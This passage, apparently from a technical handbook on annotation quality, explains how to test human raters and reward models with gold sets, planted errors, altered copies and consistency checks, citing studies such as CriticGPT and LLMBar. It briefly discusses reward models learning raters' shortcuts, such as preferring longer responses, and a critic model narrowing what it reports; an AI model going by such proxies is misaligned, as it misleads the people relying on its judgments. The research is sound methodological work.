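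Dropping disputed items could be worse when checking for reliance on superficial cues. If experts tend to split when a long, confident answer is subtly wrong, dropping those items removes the cases that would reveal raters' reliance on length. It is better to adjudicate the disputed items and report results with and without them. Adjudication will not settle all of them, because some have no single right answer.

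### Copied summaries in early language-model training

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the first attempts to train language models on human preferences. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters hired through Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. When the researchers compared the raters' choices with their own, they noticed that a shortcut had affected the experiment.

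After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters nonetheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They liked summaries consisting of the source's first three sentences even more than the model's.

Copied summaries were more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model was accurate on 26 and 29 of them, while a model trained on human-written summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. But the researchers thought accuracy alone couldn't explain why raters preferred copied text to good human summaries. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, so raters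 who relied on that check could work fast.

The project used hidden test items. Scale AI collected items on which several trusted raters agreed, mixed them into the work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted raters also favoured copied text, freelancers who did the same would have scored well. The test items also came from the model before training, so they could be told apart from the real work once training had changed the model's style.

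Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with closer supervision. They collected labels in large batches, gave raters feedback and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They kept only raters who agreed with the researchers often enough, and measured that agreement throughout the project. Raters chose between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%, compared with 25% in the earlier project. The corrected figures below are calculated by putting these chance rates into the formula for kappa.

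| Agreement on summaries of Reddit posts | 2019 | 2019, corrected | 2020 | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Between a rater and a researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Between researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

After correction, researchers agreed with one another about equally in both projects, but raters agreed with the researchers much more in the second. In 2019, raters agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as would happen if the raters shared a shortcut. That eight-point gap could be due to chance, since it is based on 100 items, but the gap between 38% and 61% is much harder to explain by chance.

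The 2020 figures for raters and researchers come from different sets of comparisons. The 77% and the 73% between researchers cover summaries from one model, while the 72% covers the whole training set, where raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Much else changed between the two projects, including the models and the hiring, so the table can't show whether any one part of the new protocol improved agreement.

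Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", so matching the researchers' judgments was the goal rather than a proxy for it. But a single researcher's label was a noisy measure of those judgments. If researchers made mistakes independently, 73% agreement implies that each was right about 84% of the time. A perfect rater would then match a researcher on only 84% of items, and a true improvement of 10 points would be measured as 6.8 points. In general, when a reference label is right with probability $g$ and its errors are independent of the raters' errors, the measured difference between protocols is the true difference multiplied by $2g - 1$. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but part of that rise may only reflect people adopting a colleague's view, as with the *SummEval* experts.

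Stiennon and colleagues also checked for drift in raters' standards. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same baseline model, so a change over time in raters' preference between the two would have suggested drift. Their preference stayed roughly constant.

### Accuracy and agreement side by side

Later projects often have a separate team label the gold set. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used such a team to check ratings of 5,364 responses from nine language models. Three trained raters scored each response for six qualities, and a more experienced team scored a random 210 of the responses, also three times each. The researchers also added attention checks, which were responses they had ruined by reversing the word order, deleting up to a third of the characters or attaching them to the wrong prompt.

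The results look contradictory. Raters passed more than 97% of the attention checks and were 91% accurate on the gold set. All three gave the same score 81% of the time. Yet alpha was only 0.28, and the correlation between raters' and experts' average scores was 0.33.

| Quality | Accuracy on the gold set | Correlation with experts | All three raters agree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 84% | 0.56 | 68% | 0.47 |
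| Completeness | 87% | 0.47 | 67% | 0.47 |
| Logical correctness | 92% | 0.37 | 90% | 0.31 |
| Conciseness | 95% | 0.12 | 88% | 0.15 |

Accuracy is highest for conciseness, even though the raters' scores are least informative about the experts' scores there, and lowest for helpfulness, where they are most informative. This is partly because the researchers counted a rating as accurate if it fell anywhere between the lowest and highest of the three expert scores. If the experts gave a response 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, a rating of 3, 4 or 5 was accurate.

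The other reason is that most responses were good. A rater who gave almost everything full marks for conciseness would usually land within the experts' range and agree with colleagues, even without noticing which responses rambled. The attention checks wouldn't catch this rater, because even a careless reader notices reversed sentences. A team comparing protocols on such data should look at the correlation, or at accuracy on the responses that experts marked down. Spiliopoulou and colleagues deserve credit for publishing all the figures, since the 91% alone would have been misleading.

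### A blind comparison of human and model labels

Experts can also compare two finished sets of labels without knowing where either came from. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, used this design to test whether agreement with people is a good measure of the quality of a language model's labels. The labels were for 2,560 messages that teachers sent to an AI assistant, and came from a list of 72 codes for what a teacher wanted, such as grading or unit planning. A message could have several codes and usually had about two.

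Three trained people and five language models coded the messages. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of codes by dividing the number of codes in both sets by the number in at least one. If one coder marks grading and feedback and another marks feedback and unit planning, the overlap is one third. On the roughly 285 messages that all three people had coded, the average overlap between people was 0.52. The average overlap between people and models was 0.30, so the models did worse by the usual standard.

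The verifier, an education researcher with teaching experience who had not worked on the coding, then judged 855 pairs of code sets in random order. The verifier could prefer one set, call both adequate, or call neither adequate. Of these pairs, 555 compared a person's codes with a model's. The verifier had a preference in 515 of them and chose the human codes 51.5% of the time. The 95% interval for that share runs from 47.0% to 55.9%, so the verifier may have had a slight preference in either direction, but not a large one.

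The verifier was probably not choosing at random, although random choices would also produce an even split. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the human coders in 58.8% of decisive comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37.3%, and random choices would produce differences this large among the five models less than 1% of the time. The even split therefore depends on which models the researchers included.

For some codes, the human coders agreed with one another fairly well, but the verifier endorsed the models' labels more often than theirs. The code for skills in English language arts had a human overlap of 0.48. The verifier endorsed it 61% of the time when only a model had applied it and 30% when only a person had. For planning an entire lesson, the human overlap was 0.50 and the figures were 56% and 32%. For unit planning, the verifier endorsed 79% of the models' applications and none of the people's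 three. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders had learned to apply these codes too narrowly. For other codes, the verifier endorsed the human coders' labels more often. It endorsed "tiered scaffolding" (adapting support to pupils' levels) 86% of the time when people applied it and 27% when models did.

The explanation that people coded too narrowly only partly fits the results. Coders who apply a code too cautiously should be right when they do apply it, yet the verifier rejected most of those applications too. The verifier also chose between whole sets of codes, so it could have favored a set containing a given code because of the other codes in that set. Half the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases, and with 18 cases, 60% has a margin of error of about 23 points. With more than 70 codes, some would show a reversal by chance.

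A larger limitation is that the study had only one verifier, so there is no way to calculate how often a second expert would have made the same choices. Three of the models assigned more codes per message than the human coders did (1.64 to 2.10, against 1.52), so an expert who preferred fuller answers might have favoured them for that reason. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have endorsed the human coders' reading. They think the study shows that agreement and expert judgment can diverge, not that the human coders were systematically wrong.

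### How many items a comparison needs

A team can use either design to compare two protocols, but small gold sets give vague answers. Suppose raters label 400 gold items under the old protocol and a different 400 under the new one, and accuracy is near 70% in both cases. The 95% interval on the difference is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx \pm 0.0635,$$

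or about 6.35 percentage points either way. A measured gain of five points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 70% to 75%, the team would need about 1,250 items per protocol, which is a lot of expert labelling.

Labelling the same items under both protocols is more efficient. Here is one possible result for 400 items.

| | New label right | New label wrong | Total |
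|---|---|---|---|
| Old label right | 260 | 20 | 280 |
| Old label wrong | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. The 260 items that both protocols got right and the 80 that both got wrong cancel out, so the uncertainty comes only from the other 60. If $b$ is the share of items that only the new protocol got right and $c$ the share that only the old one did, the interval on the difference is

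$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 0.10$, $c = 0.05$ and $n = 400$, this margin is about 3.8 points, so the gain is 5 ± 3.8 points and the interval excludes zero. With separate items for each protocol, it would have been 5 ± 6.2 points. Using the same items narrows the interval because some items are hard under any protocol. It would not do so if success under one protocol were unrelated to success under the other.

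This design also saves expert time. When there are two possible labels, experts need to judge only the items the protocols labelled differently, 60 in this example. Those judgments are enough to estimate the five-point gain, but not the accuracy of either protocol. The experts still shouldn't know which protocol produced which label.

Different people should label each item under the two protocols, because a rater who has seen an item may remember it. The team should assign raters to protocols at random, since otherwise the protocol that scores higher may just have had better raters. Even then, these intervals are too narrow if only a few people did the labelling. Suppose each rater labels 20 of the separate items, and the correctness of any two labels by the same rater has a correlation of 0.05. The interval then widens by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 19 \times 0.05}$, or about 1.4, from 6.35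 points to 8.9. Using more raters with fewer items each reduces this problem.

### When experts share the bias

Experts may like long, confident answers as much as anyone, and a fairly small bias of this kind is enough to mislead a team. In the earlier example, one group of raters picked the longer response 80% of the time and was right on 63% of items, while a second group picked it 20% of the time and was right on 72%. Suppose experts pick the longer response on 30% of items without judging substance, and judge the rest correctly 90% of the time. They would be right on 81% of items, well ahead of both groups, but they would agree with the first group on about 70% of items and with the second, more accurate group on only 67%.

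So the gold set would rank the two groups in the wrong order. With these numbers, that happens whenever experts follow length on more than about 21% of items. More experts help if each decides separately whether to follow length, but restoring the right order takes a majority vote of seven. If they all follow length on the same items, adding experts doesn't help.

Experts make persistent mistakes in practice. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* examined 240 skin lesions. Misclassification was lowest when specialists gave the first, second and third opinions on every lesion. Some errors remained even then, and diagnoses of some early melanomas were inconsistent under every strategy. The study of crowdsourced ground truth sent disputes back for relabelling because earlier work had suggested that experts' labels were not always better than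 the crowd's.

A study can avoid relying on anyone's taste by using items with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests. These references are better, but they can still be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged items where the pattern of models' answers suggested that the reference label was wrong. These made up 2% of one set of mathematics comparisons with known answers, 10% of a set of code comparisons that relied on tests, and 15% of a set of chat comparisons. The flags mark probable rather than confirmed errors. Verifiable items also cover only part of the work, and a protocol that helps raters check arithmetic may not improve their judgment of medical advice.

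The other reply is to choose experts who are unlikely to share habits, for example from different institutions, professions or schools of thought. Thomas and colleagues argue that when people from different backgrounds reach consensus on a difficult item, it is probably an unusually clear example. They want researchers to report who the raters were, because the same consensus among close colleagues is weaker evidence.

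A team can also use verifiable items to test its experts. It can give them some comparisons in which the longer response is demonstrably wrong and others in which the shorter one is, without telling them which is which. If the experts do much worse on the first kind, they are probably favouring longer responses, and the team should fix that before using their labels to judge anyone else's.

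## Planted errors and altered copies as tests of raters

A team can check whether experts favour longer responses by giving them comparisons with a demonstrably right answer. It can test its ordinary raters in a similar way by altering responses itself, so that it knows exactly what differs and which version is better.

One way to test raters is to plant errors in answers and count how often the raters catch them. For example, someone on the team might change "divisible by 400" to "divisible by 200" in the short answer to the leap-year question. The answer still correctly says that 1900 was not a leap year, but its rule now wrongly makes 1800 one, so a rater who checks only the verdict on 1900 will miss the error.

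An altered copy keeps the facts and changes the presentation. For example, the team could spread a short correct answer over three paragraphs under a bold heading, and cut the wrong answer down to one blunt sentence. If a rater preferred the wrong answer in the originals but prefers the correct one in the altered copies, the rater may well be choosing by presentation.

### Setting the cue against the substance

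In ordinary comparisons, a superficial cue often points to the better response, so a rater who follows it can look competent. The earlier shared-cue model, in which raters follow length with probability $q$ and are otherwise right 75% of the time, shows how much reliance on the cue these comparisons hide.

| Share of correct choices | Light reliance on length ($q = 0.2$) | Heavy reliance ($q = 0.8$) |
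|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 80% | 95% |
| Shorter response is better | 60% | 15% |
| Ordinary mix of items | 72% | 63% |

Raters who judge by length score higher than other raters on pairs where the longer response is better. On the ordinary mix of pairs they score nine points lower, and a team would need about 420 pairs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On pairs where the shorter response is better they score 45 points lower, and about 20 pairs per group would be enough.

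The gap between the first two rows equals $q$ (80 − 60 = 20 and 95 − 15 = 80). A team can therefore estimate how much raters rely on length by preparing each pair twice, once with the better response longer and once with it shorter.

The team shouldn't count every changed preference as evidence that raters rely on length, because raters are inconsistent anyway. If they judge afresh each time, even raters who ignore length would change their minds on 37.5% of pairs. When raters rely lightly on length, 32% of preferences move with it and 12% move against it, and the team wants the difference, 20 percentage points. When they rely on it heavily, the figures are 81% and 1%.

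Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a test made up of 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In 319 of them, the adversarial set, the wrong response tends to look better. For many of these, the researchers found a second instruction that resembled the first and used a stronger model's response to it as the wrong answer, which produced polished text that answered a different question. They discarded pairs that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand. Two experts who had not built the test agreed on 75 of 80 sampled pairs, so the right answers were fairly clear.

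The judges were language models, not crowd workers, but the results show why such pairs are useful for comparing protocols. GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the 100 more natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. When the researchers added written rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, accuracy rose by 2 points on the natural pairs and by almost 8 on the adversarial ones. When they kept the rules but also asked for reasoning before the verdict, accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 76.6% on the adversarial pairs and by only one point on the natural ones. The reasoning often leaned further towards the response that looked better.

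A score on adversarial pairs does not estimate a rater's accuracy on ordinary work. It can also mislead if the plainer response is better in every pair, since a rater who noticed the pattern could get full marks without reading the responses. Including pairs in which the polished response is better prevents this.

### Altered copies in practice

Changing only one thing about a response is hard. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. The model then rewrote the exaggerated version to tone that feature down, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Any other changes the model tends to make should then appear in both versions.

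Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, their choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated features (−0.12), while a strong reward model's choices correlated positively (0.36). People chose the flattering version about half the time, compared with 75% to 85% for language models acting as judges. So we can't assume that raters fall for every cue. The exaggeration may also have been too obvious. One sample response on the benefits of exercise includes the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis", which would put many readers off, and milder jargon might have worked better.

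The two versions in the sample pair for length differ in substance as well as length. Both list the same three benefits of exercise, but the long one also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. A rater who chooses the long version may prefer it for the extra information.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect among lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to write legal work, such as client emails and case analyses, at an excellent, good or intermediate level of quality. Practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then either compared two outputs directly or scored each one against a detailed rubric. In direct comparisons, they preferred the output meant to be better 66.9% of the time. With the rubric, they gave that output the higher score only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), and the work took more than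 twice as long.

In 99.3% of the pairs, the output from the higher level was also the longer one, so the apparent clear advantage of direct comparison could reflect a preference for longer outputs.

Twelve of the lawyers later judged altered versions of pairs they had already seen, 300 in all. The excellent output in each pair stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter before. The lawyers' preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 27 points (95% interval 11 to 41). If being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would have chosen it about 57% of the time at equal length. Length would then account for about two thirds of its original lead over 50%.

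Yang and colleagues do not call this a bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of what a client needs, and the new versions may also have been better in other ways. They reversed the lengths only for direct comparisons, so it is unknown whether rubric scores would have been less affected. Still, the test casts doubt on how much of the apparent advantage of direct comparison came from judging quality. The size of the length difference hardly mattered in the original data. Lawyers favoured the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. Excluding only the pairs with extreme differences might therefore do very little to control the effect of length.

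Tone can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models a hidden instruction to respond cautiously or assertively, or no instruction about tone. Crowd workers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves as a stand-in for experts. The results exclude responses that refused the request.

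| Tone of the response | Crowd workers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Largest share of errors the crowd could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the first figure by the second, which assumes that every error the crowd marked was real. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per tone, so this ratio is rough and their ranking of the three tones could be partly chance. But the gap for assertive responses is far too large to be explained by chance. A team that used the crowd's marks would have concluded that assertive responses were the most accurate.

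In a companion experiment, similar crowd workers reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 on factual errors, which Hosking and colleagues call good. In an attention check where one response belonged to a different prompt, the workers rated that response lower more than 97% of the time.

The tone instruction also changed the content, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. A team could isolate tone by planting the same factual error in an assertive and a hedged version of one response, showing each version to a different group of raters, and comparing how often each group catches the error.

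### Catches and false alarms

A rater could catch every planted error by marking every response as flawed, so a test also needs clean items. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that raters flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that they flag.

Suppose a team gives raters 100 flawed and 100 clean responses. Under the old protocol, the raters flag 60 of the flawed responses and 10 of the clean ones. The team then adds a warning that errors are common, and a comparable group flags 80 of the flawed responses and 30 of the clean ones. The second group catches a third more errors but also wrongly flags three times as many clean responses.

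Signal detection theory, the basis of Gianeselli's model of raters' thresholds, can separate better judgment from greater suspicion. If suspicion follows one bell curve for clean responses and another for flawed ones, the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

Here $z(p)$ is the value with a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution below it. If raters can't tell flawed responses from clean ones, the two rates are equal and d′ is 0. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

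Under the old protocol, $z(0.6)$ is 0.25 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28, so d′, the difference between them, is 1.53. Under the new protocol, d′ is 1.37. If the second group had told flawed responses from clean ones as well as the first group did, they would have caught about 84 of the flawed responses while flagging 30 of the clean ones. They caught 80, so their extra catches came from flagging responses more readily rather than from better discrimination.

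The small drop in d′ doesn't prove that raters got worse. With 100 items of each kind, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.73 to 0.40, even if all the judgments are independent. But the extra catches are no evidence of better judgment. Overall accuracy also shows no improvement, at 75% under both protocols.

In real work, where flaws are usually less common, the new protocol could look much worse. If 100 of every 1,000 responses are flawed, the old raters would raise 150 flags, of which 40% would be right. The new raters would raise 350, of which only 23% would be right. That might still be acceptable for medical advice, where a missed error could hurt someone and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. The team should then describe the change as a lower threshold and justify it on those grounds.

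Showing a flawed response next to its clean original prevents a suspicious rater from passing the test by rejecting everything, because the rater can't reject both. But it also makes the task easier than ordinary work, since comparing the two versions shows where the flaw is.

### Planted bugs and misleading summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used planted flaws to test a protocol change. OpenAI asked people to write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and to record what it was. Other people then listed every flaw they could find, either unaided or while shown eight criticisms from a language model. The unaided group found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and the group shown criticisms found it 45% of the time (each with a standard error of five points). Even the unaided group was told to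 look for flaws, so raters who are only choosing between two summaries would probably catch fewer.

The researchers worried that people might accept whatever the model suggested, so they asked the writer of each misleading summary to judge the criticisms. The writers judged 73% of the criticisms made without assistance to be valid, and 71% of those made with it, which suggests that people were not simply accepting the model's suggestions. But people with assistance made more criticisms. The number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Without summaries known to be clean, there is no false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′.

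OpenAI researchers applied the method to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each one. The contractors also checked that a language model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run the programs and typically spent about 50 minutes on each. They caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that the researchers had trained to criticise code.

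Contractors agreed much more on whether a code review mentioned the planted bug than on questions such as whether it was comprehensive. They also agreed more on which of two reviews was better when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. Knowing the bug made the reviews easier to score, so a team that adds planted errors to its workload may see agreement rise for that reason alone.

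The researchers had to track false alarms separately because reviews that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to include invented problems and trivial complaints. On naturally occurring bugs, people working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. The assisted reviews contained more invented problems and trivial complaints than the unaided ones, but fewer than reviews by CriticGPT alone. Contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unaided ones in 60.4% of comparisons.

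The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater who saw its criticism marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without criticisms, second raters did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. If the extra faults were real, two raters working without criticisms had often missed the same faults and agreed that the answer was good. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some reviewers may have deferred to its criticisms.

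A further experiment tested whether criticisms helped people choose the right answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem, without running either. Tests had already shown which program worked. Criticisms from an early version of the model made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too hard for that version, since they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs. Even so, if a protocol is meant to produce preference labels, the result is a reason to measure how often raters choose correctly as well as how often they catch errors.

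### How planted errors differ from ordinary ones

Planted errors are not a random sample of the errors raters meet. In the CriticGPT study, the planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than natural bugs that a previous rater had found. Natural bugs that nobody has found could be even harder to catch, and there is no list of them to sample from. Some planted errors are much too easy, like the mismatched responses that Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers caught 97% of the time. Because the catch rate depends so heavily on who planted the errors and how, it is a poor guide to the share of real errors raters miss. It is more useful for comparing protocols on the same items, though a protocol could still help raters catch planted errors without helping them catch natural ones.

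A team can reduce this problem by collecting errors that experts found in past work, sorting them by type, and planting new ones in similar proportions. Results for each type are more informative than one total, because catch rates can differ widely between types, as they did in Beck and colleagues' test of wrong suggestions.

How often people catch errors also depends on how common the errors are. Studies of visual search, the kind of task that airport baggage screeners do, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. One possible reason, under the threshold model, is that people raise their threshold when targets are rare. A rater with a d′ of 1.53 who wants to be right as often as possible should catch about 78% of errors if half the responses are flawed, but only about 12% if 5% are flawed, because the best threshold is then much higher. Planting errors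 in half the items could therefore make raters seem far more watchful than they normally are. A realistic rate requires many more items, since at 5% a batch must contain 2,000 items to include 100 flawed ones.

Raters may also learn to recognise the tests. If one person plants all the errors, raters may notice that person's style and can then concentrate on those items. According to McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on code with planted bugs, learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among those bugs. Raters who earn bonuses for finding planted errors could narrow their attention in the same way.

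To check whether the planted bugs were recognisable, the researchers trained language models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, though larger ones did better. A simpler check is to ask a few people to pick the test items out of a mixed batch. If they do better than chance without finding the actual errors, raters probably can too. Making harmless edits to the clean items also helps, so that signs of editing don't give the flawed ones away.

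### Repeat and reworded questions

A repeat question shows a rater the same item again later, and a reworded question presents the same content in different words. Both are easy to prepare because neither needs a known right answer.

People are less consistent than most projects assume. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked 16 crowd workers to label 200 short texts, then label them again two weeks later. The four tasks ranged from spotting offensive language to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. These figures are probably lower than usual, because the researchers chose items on which previous annotators had disagreed. Earlier studies found that consistency falls as the interval between labellings grows, and many projects repeat items within a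 single session, when raters may just remember their answers.

A repeat test can't detect a stable shortcut. A rater who always picks the longer response will pick the same one two weeks later, even if the team rewords the question, as long as the same response is still longer. In the shared-cue model, this rater is 100% consistent and 60% accurate. A careful rater who is right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes vary from day to day, gives the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. A team that chose between them by consistency would keep the first rater, even though the second is more accurate.

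In the LLMBar tests, the model SteamSHP chose the same response in 88.8% of the adversarial pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, but its accuracy on those pairs was 31.1%, well below chance.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest reading consistency and agreement together. When raters agree with themselves and with each other, the researchers take the task to be straightforward and the labels good. However, two raters who always choose by length would also agree in both ways. The researchers tried to validate their scheme by having experts classify the items as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but these judgments did not explain the pattern of agreement.

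Inconsistent raters can have a large effect on a dataset. In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for repeated and reworded items in two public collections of ratings. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as maximally harmful, and a reworded version as not harmful at all. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

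Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the harm ratings changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators had rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, so the filter shifted the verdicts towards "harmful" as well as removing random noise.

The changed labels may not be better. The prompts had no reference labels, and consistency may be tied to severity simply because someone who scores every prompt near 100 has almost no room to be inconsistent, whether or not they read carefully. Removing annotators will also reverse some close votes by chance. A team can estimate how many by removing the same number of annotators at random and counting how often the majority changes.

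Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect someone who misunderstands a criterion the same way every time, for example by always reading "helpful" as "informative". Before discarding inconsistent annotators, a team could test them and the consistent annotators on the same mix of planted errors, clean items, and pairs in which the longer response has less substance. If the consistent annotators have no higher d′ and prefer the longer response just as often, there is little reason to trust their labels more.

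## Testing a protocol by the reward model it trains

A team can test directly whether a protocol change, such as removing inconsistent annotators, improves a reward model. The team trains one reward model on labels from the old protocol and another on labels from the new one, then compares their downstream accuracy, which is how often each picks the better response on a separate test set.

Random mistakes do little harm in training, as Reidsma and Carletta's simulation showed, so this test gives more weight to systematic ones. But the test can miss real improvements. If raters make independent mistakes, labels that are 75% accurate and labels that are 90% accurate produce nearly the same reward model once there are enough of them.

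### Setting up the comparison

Ideally, two randomly assigned groups of raters label the same pairs of responses, one group under each protocol. The team then trains one reward model on each group's labels. Both models start from the same language model, called the base model, and use the same number of pairs and the same training settings, so that only the labels differ.

A reward model's score depends heavily on its base model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 base models on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench, a popular set of about 3,000 comparisons. Replacing the usual choice, a model from Meta's Llama 3 family, with the best alternative of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14%. Scores also differed between versions of the same model. Reward models trained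 from the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, while those trained from a version with extra training on example responses scored 84.2. If a team switches to a newer base model when it changes its protocol, the base model could easily account for the whole gain.

If the new protocol is slower, the team needs two comparisons. Training reward models on equal numbers of labels from each protocol shows whether the new labels are better. Training them on the number of labels the same budget would buy under each protocol shows whether the new labels are worth the extra cost.

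The team should also train each reward model several times, because its score depends partly on random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. A starting number called the seed determines these choices. If scores from different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two single runs is about ±1.4 points. Averaging five runs per protocol narrows it to about ±0.6.

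Retraining with new seeds measures only the random variation in training, though. If one protocol happened to get better raters, its reward models will do better with every seed. To include variation between raters, the team can split each protocol's raters into five groups and train each run on one group's labels. Each model then learns from fewer labels, but the spread between runs reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

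### Why held-out labels are a poor test

The easiest test set is a share of the labels that the team sets aside before training. These held-out labels show whether the reward model has learned to predict its raters' judgments. But they contain the same biases as the training labels, so a model scores higher if it learns those biases.

The earlier shared-cue model shows how misleading this can be. The longer response is better on 60% of items, and raters who follow length 80% of the time choose it on 95% of those items and on 85% of the rest. A reward model that looks only at length will match

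$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 91\%$$

of their labels. A perfect reward model, which always prefers the better response, will match only

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 63\%.$$

Here are the same two reward models tested on three sets of answers.

| Reward model | Labels from raters who rely heavily on length (80%) | Labels from raters who rely lightly on it (20%) | Correct answers |
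|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the longer response | 91% | 64% | 60% |
| Always prefers the better response | 63% | 72% | 100% |

With enough labels, a reward model learns which response most raters would choose. Most raters choose the longer response when they rely heavily on length, and the better response when they rely on it lightly. If a new protocol moved raters from heavy to light reliance, the reward model's held-out accuracy would therefore fall from 91% to 72%, while its true accuracy would rise from 60% to 100%.

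Testing both reward models on the new protocol's labels would rank them correctly here, 72% against 64%. But if the change had instead made raters rely more on length, the same test would favour the worse model by 91% to 63%. The test labels therefore need to come from outside both protocols. So do the labels a team uses to decide when to stop training, because otherwise the team will keep the version that best imitates its raters.

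Using different people for the test set helps with some biases. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied datasets of examples written by crowd workers. Models did better when the input identified who wrote each example, and often did worse on examples from people who had not contributed to the training data. The paper recommends using separate annotators for training and test sets. A model then gets no credit for learning one person's habits, but it still gets credit for learning a habit that most people share, such as favouring longer responses.

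### The Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this comparison while building a large preference dataset at Skywork AI. They started with a reward model trained on a small seed dataset, then added pairs that people had checked under one of three protocols.

Under raw labelling, annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. In the second protocol, they also saw information that language models had generated about the task, including what a good response should contain and a guideline for judging that pair. The full protocol added outside tools and detailed rules for using them. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts, and had a language model run code to see whether it worked. They could consult language models on other questions, but had to make the final choice themselves.

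| Training data | Average benchmark score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 71.0 | |
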